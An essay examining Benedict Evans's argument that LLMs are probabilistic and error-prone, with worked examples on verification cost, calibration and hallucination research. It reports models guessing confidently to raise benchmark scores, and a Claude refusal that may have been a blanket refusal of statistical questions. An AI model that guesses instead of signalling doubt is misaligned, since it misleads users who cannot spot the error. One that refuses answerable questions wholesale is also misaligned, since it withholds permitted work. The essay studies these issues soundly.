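# Benedict Evans on LLM error rates and probabilistic versus deterministic software

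## Benedict Evans and the two kinds of software he contrasts

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who writes about how new technology affects companies and industries. Since 2023 he has written mainly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Engineers train an LLM on an enormous body of text, and it then produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by its estimated probability. Evans therefore calls LLMs probabilistic, and contrasts them with the deterministic software that companies already run, such as a database query that returns whatever its rules lead to. An LLM produces something that looks like a good answer and is often right, but it is sometimes wrong, and the reader frequently can't tell when.

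Evans started as an equity analyst in investment banking, then did strategy work at the phone company Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans* page. He joined the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2014 as a partner and analyst, and left in 2020 to work for himself, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He now writes essays and a weekly newsletter, which goes to close to 200,000 people by his own count on his home page, *What matters in tech?* He is probably best known for a long slide deck, which he had made every year or so since 2013. He told Stratechery that he had moved to two a year because so much was changing. The biography on his site lists Alphabet, Amazon, L'Oréal, Swiss Re and Vodafone among the companies that have heard him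 present. Those audiences help explain why he mostly asks what a large company could do with an LLM right away. He argues from surveys, small trials of his own and the history of earlier technologies.

Evans calls himself a centrist on how big a change AI is. He told the podcast behind Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans* that AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only that. Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, from May 2026, uses the internet and mobile as the comparison and describes this as his most controversial opinion. He bases the view on a pattern he calls the platform shift: every ten to fifteen years the industry moves to a new base, from mainframes to PCs to the web to smartphones, and new companies grow up on it until it becomes ordinary. This is his base case, but he has a large reservation. In the November 2025 edition of his deck,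 *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) pointed out that people knew the physical limits on what next year's PC or phone could do, whereas nobody knows how much better LLMs could get. His estimate of AI's size is therefore linked to his view of its errors, because if LLMs came to do any office task reliably and unaided, the comparison with the iPhone would be an understatement.

### One question put to a database and to an LLM

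Take a question with a definite answer: which economics paper have other authors cited most often?

To answer it with a database, someone first has to build a table with one row per paper and columns for title, author, journal and number of citations. A user then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for such requests, which amounts to "sort the rows by citations, largest first, and give me the title in the top row". The program sorts the rows and copies out one title. It cannot return a paper that isn't in the table. If the table lacks the right paper or holds a wrong count, the answer will be wrong, but anyone can open the table and check. Evans (2018) recalled in *Ways to think about machine learning* that before relational databases arrived in the late 1970s, a request for all the customers who bought one product and lived in one city generally needed a custom engineering project.

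An LLM on its own has no table to sort. It has some billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the program predicts text well. The software cuts the question into tokens (words or parts of words), runs them through the weights and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole thing again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

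P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

In that product, a token scores well if it fits the text so far, given the patterns in the training data, but nothing represents whether the paper exists.

In his December 2023 deck, *AI, and everything else*, Evans (2023) illustrates LLM error with a reference to a paper that does not exist, an example he credits to the economist David Smerdon. Evans reconstructs how a model could arrive at it. Papers in economic history have the most citations, Douglass North is among the most cited authors, his most-cited joint paper appeared in *The Journal of Economic History*, and economics papers most commonly have two authors. Combining these produces a reference with North's name, a co-author and a plausible journal. Each part is a sensible guess about what such an answer tends to contain.

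That chain is a human interpretation of the result, and no one found it by examining the weights. It also understates how much LLMs can get right. Training leaves a great deal of accurate information in the weights, and for a famous paper the most likely continuation is often the true one. Evans allows for this when he writes that the model has trained on everything but "half-remembers it". Many chatbots can now also search the web or write a database query. The database then sorts by rule, but the LLM still determines what to request and how to report the results.

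### Tasks for a computer, tasks for an intern

The May 2025 edition of the deck *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2025) expands the contrast into three categories. Traditional software is deterministic and suits tasks that are easy to explain to a computer, such as calculating pay by multiplying hours by the rate and subtracting tax. Machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in examples, is probabilistic and suits tasks that are hard to explain to a computer. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a cat, but a program can learn approximate rules from a million pictures of cats. LLMs are also probabilistic, and Evans suggests, with a question mark, that they suit tasks that are "easy to explain to an intern".

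The last two differ in how a person sets the task. The seat manufacturer in Evans's 2018 essay used a cheap camera and a neural network in a system that only spotted wrinkles in fabric, whereas a user describes the task to an LLM in a sentence. One sample request in the May 2026 deck is for the top concerns on customer calls over the last six months. An intern would understand that at once, but a programmer would spend years trying to define "concern" in logical steps.

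By then Evans had changed the scheme. In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) describes adding probabilistic systems on top of deterministic ones, and he sorts tasks into old and new kinds of automation. The old kind covers anything people can describe in logical steps. The new kind covers anything with enough training data, and anything where "verification is scalable", meaning that checking the output stays practical as the output grows. I think the verification condition is the important revision. A manager can tell from how easy a task is to explain whether an LLM can attempt it, but can tell little about whether anyone can use the result.

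The intern comes from "infinite interns", a phrase Evans used in 2018, before LLMs, to describe machine learning. He also used "infinite ten year olds", and both phrases emphasized the quantity of work a computer could do. A computer could sort photos about as well as a ten-year-old, perhaps a fifteen-year-old, but he thought it might never match an intern, who can pick out the really interesting picture. Still, a company with a million fifteen-year-olds could listen to every phone call and find the angry ones, which no company would pay people to do.

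In *Are better models better?*, from January 2025, Evans uses the intern comparison to argue that checking the work of a hundred interns, some of it bad, still beats doing everything from scratch. This holds only while checking the work takes less effort than doing it. The word "intern" is now out of date as a measure of skill, since the May 2026 deck itself quotes Mark Zuckerberg on one or two people building in a week what used to take dozens of people months. The comparison works better as a description of who is responsible for the work.

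### What "deterministic" has to mean

Evans uses "deterministic" rather loosely. Engineers usually mean that the same input gives the same output. Someone comparing a database with an LLM may mean that the output follows rules a person can inspect. In everyday talk about computers, the word can come close to meaning "correct". Evans mixes these meanings when he writes that fifty years of consumer computing have taught people to expect computers to be right, and then defines "right" as predictable and deterministic.

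A program can be repeatable and inspectable and still be wrong. Suppose that whoever built the table of economics papers stored the citation counts as text instead of numbers. Text sorts character by character, and 9 comes after 4, so "999" ranks above "45000". The query then returns the same wrong paper every time, by rules that anyone can read.

An LLM can also be repeatable and wrong. Suppose that, partway through an answer, the model gives the name North a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% thinly over a dozen other economists. Chatbots normally pick at random in proportion to such probabilities, so North appears in about four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The model gives each candidate token a score s, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering T shifts probability towards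 the highest-scoring token, and at a setting of zero the software always picks that token. North then appears in every run, even if it is the wrong name.

In practice, even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical text. Computers round off decimals as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In ordinary double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. Usually this doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice. Engineers can keep the order of operations constant so that every run produces the same text, but this generally slows the model down and doesn't make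 its answers more accurate.

So Evans's argument can't rest on repeatability. His own scheme confirms this, because it classes machine learning as "probabilistic" even though a typical image classifier uses no randomness when it runs and will give the same photo the same label every time. By "probabilistic" he must mean that the program estimates the answer, whether or not it uses randomness to do so.

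Evans's complaint in *Are better models better?* is that he can't know whether an LLM's figure is right without doing the work himself. Databases also contain mistakes, and LLMs are often right, so his contrast can't simply be between correct and incorrect software. His argument needs "deterministic" to mean that people can inspect how the software reaches its answer, because inspection makes correctness easy to establish. Once someone finds and fixes numbers stored as text, every later query on that column benefits. A query that picks out the right row for 1980 will look up 1970 in the same way. An LLM's right answer about 1980 is weaker evidence about 1970, even with the temperature at zero, because no readable rule connects the two.

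Hardly anybody inspects the software they depend on. A payroll clerk has never read the code but trusts it because it has worked every month, and a long enough record of right answers could earn an LLM the same trust. Evans allows for this. He writes that models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, and that it then won't necessarily matter whether they "understand". His contrast between two kinds of software therefore shows that trust in LLMs has to come from measured performance or from checking, whereas a database also has rules that people can read. It doesn't show by itself that LLMs are unfit for precise work.

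### From wrong answers to unfinished products

ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, but Evans reported in his July 2024 essay *The AI summer* that most people who tried it had played with it once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks. He was trying to explain this gap, and he saw a similar pattern among companies. The consultancy Accenture had announced $300 million of generative AI work across 300 projects, an average of $1 million each, which he interpreted as a lot of pilots.

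Evans argued that a chatbot looks like a finished product but isn't one. He thought Microsoft had fallen into this trap when it added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, in early 2023 to take on Google. LLMs look like search engines and better databases, he wrote, but "they're 'wrong' enough, and the 'wrong' is hard enough to manage", that a company has to build a product around the model instead of giving people a raw prompt and a raw output.

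The argument needs both conditions in that sentence. Frequent mistakes would be manageable if they were obvious, as they are in a rough first draft, and invisible mistakes would hardly be "wrong enough" to worry about if they were extremely rare.

The essay is less convincing as an account of why people drifted away from ChatGPT, because its usage figures can't be used to distinguish the effect of errors from the other causes Evans mentions, such as the time people take to change their habits. In a December 2024 Bain survey, which Evans reproduced in his May 2025 deck, error rates were one of eight reasons companies gave for delay. Others included security, a lack of expertise and unclear returns. ChatGPT's audience has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to Evans's May 2026 deck, though at least 80% of users sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in the whole of 2025.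 Such light use is compatible with his view of errors, but equally with people not having found much to ask. Six months after *The AI summer*, Evans tried a more direct test of his claim about errors, with a question about how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980.

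## Evans's case that a mostly right answer can be useless

The US Census Bureau published the 1980 figure, 21,982, on page 17 of a public PDF. Evans picked the question because it resembles a dull task he often does and would like to hand over, which is finding a number that already exists. In *Are better models better?*, he asked ChatGPT 4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and gave it a different kind of help each time it failed.

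Evans first asked with no help and got a specific but wrong number with no source. When he pointed the model to the census, it returned a different wrong number with a list of census sources. The first link went to the right PDF, but the number wasn't the one in the table. He then gave the model the PDF, explained exactly where in it to look, and finally asked it to browse the web. All three attempts failed.

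Once the model had the document and Evans had told it where to look, it didn't need to recall the figure from its training and had hardly any searching to do. It only had to find the row for elevator operators and the column for 1980 and copy the number where they meet. The test can't show whether the model misread the table or ChatGPT's software garbled the PDF before the model received it, but the result is the same for the user.

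In this test, Evans was bothered less by the wrong number than by having to redo the work, which is where his complaint about that comes from. Another prompt or the expensive version of ChatGPT might have been more likely to get the number right, but that was no use to him if he still couldn't tell whether it was right.

Evans's argument doesn't depend on LLMs being wrong often. Suppose a user knows that nine of a model's ten figures are right, but not which one is wrong. If the only way to find the error is to look up all ten, the model has saved no work. The argument therefore depends both on mistakes being hard to see and on checking taking about as much work as doing the job.

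That condition is less certain to hold than Evans allows, even in his own test. By the second attempt, the model had found the right PDF, though it got the last step wrong. Anyone who followed the link would still have had to search the PDF for the table, but wouldn't have had to work out that the census collected this number or where the government had put it. A page number beside the answer would have cut the remaining work to about a minute.

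One question put to one model also can't show how often LLMs fail, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. Evans takes more seriously the objection that he was using an LLM as though it were SQL. He had run into this problem before. In *Building AI products*, from June 2024, he described spending an hour on India's online visa application and then asking ChatGPT 4o about the process. Most of its points were partly or completely wrong, which he could see because he had just filled in the form. He called the test unfair for the same reason, but still relevant because nothing on the screen indicated that it was a bad question. Google shows a page of links, which implies that the answer is probably in one of them, whereas ChatGPT gave him a single answer in more or less perfect prose.

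### One number in OpenAI's own sample report

Evans took his next test from OpenAI's own marketing, so he could not be accused of choosing an unfair task. In February 2025 the company was promoting Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report with sources, and its product page included a sample report about smartphones. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans, who has analysed the mobile industry for 25 years, took one number from a table in that sample and traced where it came from.

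The table gave iOS 69% of the Japanese smartphone market and Android 31%, citing Statcounter and Statista. Evans thought both were poor sources. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because people with expensive phones use them more. Statista mostly repackages other people's data, so he compared citing it to citing "a Google search result".

He then asked whether the sources at least contained the number. Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for more than a year. He traced Statista's data, with some effort, to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which had 36% iOS and 63% Android, almost the reverse of the table. Kantar's series also jumps by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, which is odd for a count of phones in use. Evans also found a survey by a Japanese regulator that measured what he thought the table should have shown, the phones people own. It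 had 47% iOS and 53% Android, so OpenAI's table had the wrong market leader.

Evans explains the failure by dividing the task into two parts. The request was for "adoption", which could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of traffic or share of spending on apps. Choosing a meaning and then a source requires judging what the person probably wants. Evans calls this part probabilistic, and it suits an LLM. The second part is reporting the number in that source, and a number that is only close is useless. Evans says OpenAI was asking for "a deterministic answer from a probabilistic question".

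The diagnosis fits, but "deterministic" describes only part of what went wrong. Kantar and the regulator disagree by 11 points on iOS, so a careful human analyst would also have had to use judgment, and another analyst might have reached a different answer. The narrower question of what a cited source contains does have an exact answer, and the table got it wrong or, at best, repeated a Statcounter figure more than a year old.

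Evans writes that if today's model gets a table 85% right and the next one gets it 91% right, the improvement doesn't help him, because he can't trust a table with any mistakes in it. Some arithmetic supports him. If each of ten figures has an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole table is right about 20% of the time. At 91% it is right about 39% of the time, so the better model still produces more tables with errors than without. At 99.9% the whole table is right about 99% of the time. Evans accepts that a model that was always right "would change everything", but whether models can get near that is a separate dispute.

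### Is there a wrong answer, and can this user see it?

Evans thinks LLMs are useful for some tasks and not others. He first tried to sort tasks this way in *Unbundling AI* (2023), well before either test. There he showed versions of his biography that ChatGPT had invented. They were useless to anyone who wanted to know where he went to university, but would have worked well for a character in a novel.

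By 2025 Evans's argument had in effect become two questions: does the task have a wrong answer, and if so, can the person using the output easily spot it?

Marketing copy does well on both. A company that asks for a few hundred words about its own product could use many different versions, and its staff will notice if the text promises a feature the product lacks. Evans considers images and dinner ideas similar cases.

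Code can be wrong, but a programmer can check it by running it. Evans says mistakes in code are "generally easy to see (or test for)". Being able to test for them matters more, because a test is ordinary software that can check the thousandth version as easily as the first. However, a test checks only what someone thought to test. In *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz points out that output can be "correct" and still fail on something nobody stated, such as security or the ability to handle many users. Code is therefore an easy case for mistakes that make a program crash or fail a test, but much less clearly for others.

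A long report has many places to be wrong, so its usefulness depends on whether the reader can spot the errors. Evans thinks Deep Research could cut the work on a 20-page report from a couple of days to a couple of hours for someone who knows the subject deeply and "can fix all the mistakes". The same report would be dangerous for a newcomer. In *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (2025), Julian King, a programme evaluator, describes having been both kinds of reader. He always finds things to correct when an AI tool drafts something on his own topic. But when he asked one for the best gluten-free flour for fish batter, he accepted its answer, white rice flour, without question and found out at dinner that it was crispy but a little bland.

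On his May 2025 slide, Evans wrote only "use with caution" for customer support. One reason, which follows from the two questions, is that a wrong answer about a refund goes to a customer who asked because they didn't know the rules, though the company could easily recognise the mistake. The same model is much safer if it drafts replies for a support agent, who can catch the mistake before sending them.

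A table of unfamiliar data is the worst case, because every cell has a right answer and a wrong cell looks like any other. A reader without the background won't have the suspicion that led Evans to look for Kantar.

### Checking against doing

In his November 2025 deck, Evans turned this sorting into questions for a company: whether errors matter, whether software can check for them, whether people can do so efficiently if software can't, and how much software the LLM needs around it. Six months later, he had reduced most of these to the condition that "verification is scalable".

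Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had put a similar rule more simply in May 2025, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Narayanan said that AI helps despite its errors if checking the output is faster than doing the work. His example is finding a product that meets a list of specifications, which may take an hour, while checking the result against the product page takes a minute. Like Evans, he adds that errors don't matter for some uses, such as asking for ideas or for criticism of one's own ideas.

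The example works for only one kind of mistake. The product page shows whether the product meets the specifications, but finding out whether the model missed a cheaper one means doing the search. Anyone who applies the rule first has to decide which mistakes they need to catch.

Checking can also be faster than doing the work without being "scalable". In his May 2026 deck, Evans imagines software that listens to a million customer calls a day. Suppose each call lasts ten minutes and a person can check the model's summary in one minute. That easily passes Narayanan's rule, but checking every summary would take a million minutes a day, or about 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A company that wants to know what customers complain about most could check a few hundred calls and estimate how far to trust the rest. But if it has promised to call back every angry customer, checking a sample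 won't find all the ones the model missed.

Evans doesn't spell this out on his slide, but his version is the better guide for a large company, while Narayanan's is better for an individual worker. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who makes a related argument about whole economies. Catalini argues that generating work has become cheap but verifying it has not, which leaves companies with results that nobody can "confidently stand behind".

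Neither rule covers what happens when a check fails and the user tries again. Lefkowitz's essay has a formula for that:

(W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes, C is the time to check the result, and E is the price of the run, converted into working time. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the time a person would need to do the task without the model. Dividing by P accounts for retries, since a one-in-three chance means three attempts on average. A result above 1 means that using the model wastes time.

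Lefkowitz tries the formula with numbers he considers absurdly generous to AI: a 45-minute task, five minutes to write the prompt, one minute to run it and five to check the output. If half the attempts succeed, the result is 0.49, meaning the task takes about half as long with the model as by hand. At one in four it is 0.98, and at one in five it is 1.22, so using the model takes longer. He expects people to underestimate C, the checking time, especially because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures, much as gamblers remember jackpots. The usual signs of bluffing don't help people spot errors either, since an LLM has picked up every profession's jargon.

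### An invented example: ten figures for a report

In a made-up example, an analyst needs ten figures from public documents. Finding and copying each one by hand takes 12 minutes, so the job takes 120 minutes. An LLM produces all ten in 5 minutes, including the time to write the request.

If every figure comes with an exact page reference, the analyst can check each one in 2 minutes, for a total of 5 + (10 × 2) = 25 minutes. Without references, the analyst has to find each source from scratch, which takes the full 12 minutes, so the total is 5 + (10 × 12) = 125 minutes. This illustrates Evans's elevator problem. The analyst spends five minutes more than they would have without the model, even if the model got all ten figures right.

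An answer that comes with references can save time even if many of them are useless. Suppose the analyst spends 2 minutes finding out that a reference is useless and then 12 looking the figure up by hand. If seven of ten references are useless, the total is 109 minutes, still less than the 120 needed to look up all ten figures by hand.

Few products make checking this easy. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* (2026), Lefkowitz complains that chatbots come with instructions to check their answers but no tools for doing so. He wants a checkbox beside every claim and a word-for-word quotation from the source in larger type than the AI's summary. He argues that ordinary software should extract the quotation, because an LLM might garble it.

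People also miss errors when they check. Renée Richardson Gosline, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Want Better GenAI Results?* that people often overestimate their ability to find flaws in AI-written content. Her research indicates that they anchor on the AI's answer even when they know it may be wrong. The example should therefore also include the harm from missed errors, which is the number that get through multiplied by the damage each one does. Brooker (2026), in *be right*, similarly sorts defects in AI agents' work by frequency and severity.

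Suppose the model gets one figure in ten wrong, and the analyst's check catches nine out of ten errors. On average, 0.1 errors per table remain, compared with one if nobody checks. People also make mistakes, so suppose the analyst working by hand gets one figure in 500 wrong, or 0.02 errors per table. The table below gives the expected total time in minutes, assuming good page references.

| Damage from each missed error | By hand | Model, unchecked | Model, checked |
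|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a figure to mention over lunch) | 120.1 | 10 | 25.5 |
| 1 hour (an internal memo) | 121.2 | 65 | 31 |
| 40 hours (the price in a contract) | 168 | 2,405 | 265 |

The error rate is one in ten in every row, but the best choice differs each time. For lunch, the analyst should use the model's figures without checking them. For the memo, the analyst should check them. For the contract, the analyst should look up the figures by hand, even though checking the model's work is six times quicker. Narayanan's rule, taken literally, would favor using the model for the contract, because it compares only the time needed to check the work with the time needed to do it.

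Evans's claim that the number of mistakes doesn't matter also fails for the contract. Halving the model's error rate to one in twenty cuts the total for using it with checks from 265 minutes to 145, which is less than the 168 for working by hand. His claim holds up better when the references are missing. An analyst who insists on checking then spends 125 minutes however good the model is, so a better model helps only once it is safe to stop checking. With 40 hours of damage at stake, that happens at an error rate just under 0.7%, or about one wrong figure in 150. Going from 85% to 91% right falls far short of that. But the model wouldn't have to be perfect, and it could still make about three times as many mistakes as the analyst.

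## Whether better models remove the problem

Evans doesn't claim to know how reliable LLMs will become. In 2023 he called whether anyone could fix their errors one of the basic scientific questions in AI, and suspected that the experts arguing about it didn't really know. In *Are better models better?*, he wrote that understanding might emerge as the models grow, that they might get ever closer to perfect without reaching it, or that they might need a breakthrough nobody has made yet. He was firmer that "a bit more engineering", which had brought copy and paste to the iPhone, wouldn't solve the problem.

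Evans's case against waiting for better models depends on whether fewer mistakes help someone who needs every figure to be right. It also depends on whether a model can flag the figures that are probably wrong, because the user could then check only those.

### How accurate a table of fifty figures has to be

Suppose a model fills in a table of 50 figures, and each figure has the same chance p of being right, regardless of the others. The chance that the whole table is right is p^50.

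| Share of figures right | Average number wrong | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.5 | 0.03% |
| 91% | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The first two rows support Evans. Going from 85% to 91% removes three errors from the average table, but a reader who can't locate the remaining errors still has a table that is almost certainly wrong somewhere.

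The lower rows count against Evans's claim in *The Deep Research problem* that going to 100% would be "a binary change in the nature of these systems". The chance of a perfect table doesn't jump at 100%. Most of the improvement comes between 91% and 99.9%, through the ordinary percentage gains that he dismisses. The careful analyst in the earlier example, who gets one figure in 500 wrong, would produce a perfect table of this size only about 90% of the time, so a model at 99.9% would already do better. Evans's concession that 99.99% might be enough is sounder, and for a table this long, that is a higher standard than most offices get from their staff.

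The accuracy needed also depends on the length of the job, so there's no single error rate at which people can start to trust LLMs. At 99.99% accuracy per figure, a table of 500 figures has no errors 95% of the time, about the same as a table of 50 at 99.9%.

Real errors often come in clusters. Suppose the model takes its 50 figures from five sources, ten from each, and gets all ten wrong whenever it misreads a source. If it reads each source correctly 91% of the time, 91% of the figures are still right on average, but the whole table is right 62% of the time, compared with 0.9% if the errors were independent. Checking one figure from each source would reveal every error. With independent errors, five checks would usually find nothing wrong, and the other 45 figures would still contain about four mistakes.

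Checking one chatbot against another works less well when their errors cluster. If two models make independent mistakes 9% of the time, they will both be wrong about a given figure less than 1% of the time. If both copy the same bad web page, they will agree and both be wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of The Washington Post tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. Many errors came from websites that seemed to contain AI-written mistakes.

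### Replacing recall with a step that someone can check

The programmer Simon Willison started out close to Evans's view. In February 2025 he recommended Evans's Deep Research essay for its examples of convincing mistakes. In April he wrote that AI research based on search "actually works now", something he had wanted for two and a half years. Later that year he wrote that "Don't use chatbots as search engines" had been great advice but no longer was, because he found GPT-5 shockingly good at search.

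In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) dates a similar change in programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. He says both were incremental improvements, but they made coding agents, which had often gone wrong until then, dependable enough for everyday work. (An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps, using other software as tools.) He describes models crossing "an invisible line" where something that hadn't really worked starts working. Going by the table above, someone who accepts only perfect tables would have the same experience, noticing nothing as a model went from 85% to 91% and then a great deal as it went from 91% to 99%.

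Better models account for only part of this, because the products also get their answers differently now. When a chatbot searches, the LLM writes a query, ordinary software fetches the pages, and their text goes into the model's input. The model no longer has to produce the number from its weights, and the user gets a link to open. The model can still choose a poor page or copy the wrong number, as it did in both of Evans's tests. It can also miss a page, and Willison considers omissions the hardest errors to spot, since the answer has no link to what the search didn't find. In October 2025 he paid $1.10 for a search that found 19 orchestrions, a kind of mechanical orchestra, and had fact-checked only one of them when he posted the list.

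A model can also write code to calculate an answer instead of recalling it. In May 2025 Willison wanted to know what one Deep Research request to the search company Perplexity had cost. He gave Claude a screenshot of the price list and the usage data, and told it to calculate the price in JavaScript. Claude wrote 61 lines of code, and the computer ran them and printed each quantity, each price and the total, 53 cents. The multiplication was as reliable as a calculator's. However, the usage data also included 10,175 "citation tokens", which the program left out because the price list had no entry for them. If Perplexity charges for them, the total is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

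When writing larger programs, an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again, so it fixes many mistakes before a person sees the result.

Machine-checked proof is the strictest version. An LLM writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, and a small conventional program checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any that break them, however plausible they look. Mathematicians can then know that the theorem holds without reading a thousand lines of proof, but they still have to read its formal statement to make sure it means what they intended.

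All this counts against Evans's remark about engineering. Adding a search engine or a code interpreter is engineering, and it lowers the product's error rate even though the LLM is as probabilistic as before. But the models also had to get better at using these tools, since ChatGPT had access to both the PDF and the web in Evans's elevator test and still failed.

Willison is an expert programmer reporting his own experience, in a field with unusually good checks. The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, also shows rapid progress, though from a low base. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Each project passes or fails as a whole, as Evans would want. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%,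 according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though clients would still have turned down about five projects in six.

Repeating Evans's elevator test on a current model would be easy but wouldn't prove much, because his essay includes the answer. A model could find the number there, or have learned it in training, without reading the census table.

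### Whether a model can flag its own mistakes

Evans writes that LLMs are "very bad at knowing if they are wrong", which he calls a deterministic problem, but "very good at knowing if they would probably be wrong", which he calls a probabilistic one. His evidence is that Claude refused the elevator question, replying that it looked like a request for a specific piece of information and that Claude would probably hallucinate, meaning produce a plausible falsehood.

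One refusal can't establish that. Claude may have refused because of the type of question, and a model that refused every request for a statistic would have done the same. A proper test needs many questions, including some the model would get right, to see whether it declines mainly the ones it would get wrong.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, isn't enough either. A model that gets 91% of figures right and labels every one "91% likely" is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't show the reader which figures to check. Suppose it instead accurately labels 40 of the 50 figures "99%" and the other ten "59%". The table still averages 4.5 errors, but 4.1 of them are among the ten doubtful figures. A reader who checks those ten and corrects any errors has a 67% chance of a perfect table, up from 0.9%. The model is no more accurate than before,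 so a useful warning can provide much of the benefit that Evans thinks requires near-perfect accuracy.

Whether models learn to give such warnings depends on how people train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that both training and testing reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

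Their mathematical argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. Any model can take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They then prove a link between mistakes on this test and false statements that the model generates:

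generation error rate ≥ 2 × (test error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is normally small after this first stage. When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, a model can do well on the test and generate few errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from a false one.

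This implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Facts that appear only once indicate how many others the text has missed, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that there are more to find. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

This account doesn't imply that errors are unavoidable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would imitate text very badly, so δ would be large. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a stronger one, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Evans was therefore right to doubt that a model could ever be right about everything, but a model that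 errs on some inputs could still be right 99.99% of the time on the tables an office needs.

Companies then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the industry scores its tests. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose Model A can answer 70 questions out of 100 and declines the other 30. Model B has the same knowledge but guesses at those 30 and gets six right. B scores 76 to A's 70, but it gives 24 false answers and A gives none. B is much worse for Evans's purposes despite its higher score, so a rising benchmark score doesn't by itself show whether a model has become more trustworthy.

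Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would leave B with 52 points and A with 70. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9.

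Evidence is mixed on how well models estimate their own accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and attributes this in part to the people who rate answers during training, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. These findings may be compatible, because choosing among listed options is a much narrower task than writing a paragraph in a tone that raters like.

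A small trial from November 2026 suggests how the problem looks in free text. In *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked several models, without search, how two well-known writers on the dangers of AI think people should treat LLMs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave similar answers, which N8 Programs considers mistaken. GPT-6 Astra expressed doubt mainly about whether one writer had stated his position as explicitly as the other, so a reader guided by that doubt would have checked a detail and accepted the main claim.

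"Very good" is therefore too strong a description of what LLMs can do. They carry usable information about their own likely errors, but whether users see it depends on the question and the product.

### Voting questions in October 2026

Voting rules are a hard case by Evans's standards, because questions about them have right answers and the people asking don't know those answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products before the November midterm elections. Researchers took questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The errors in 5.9% of answers could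 have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

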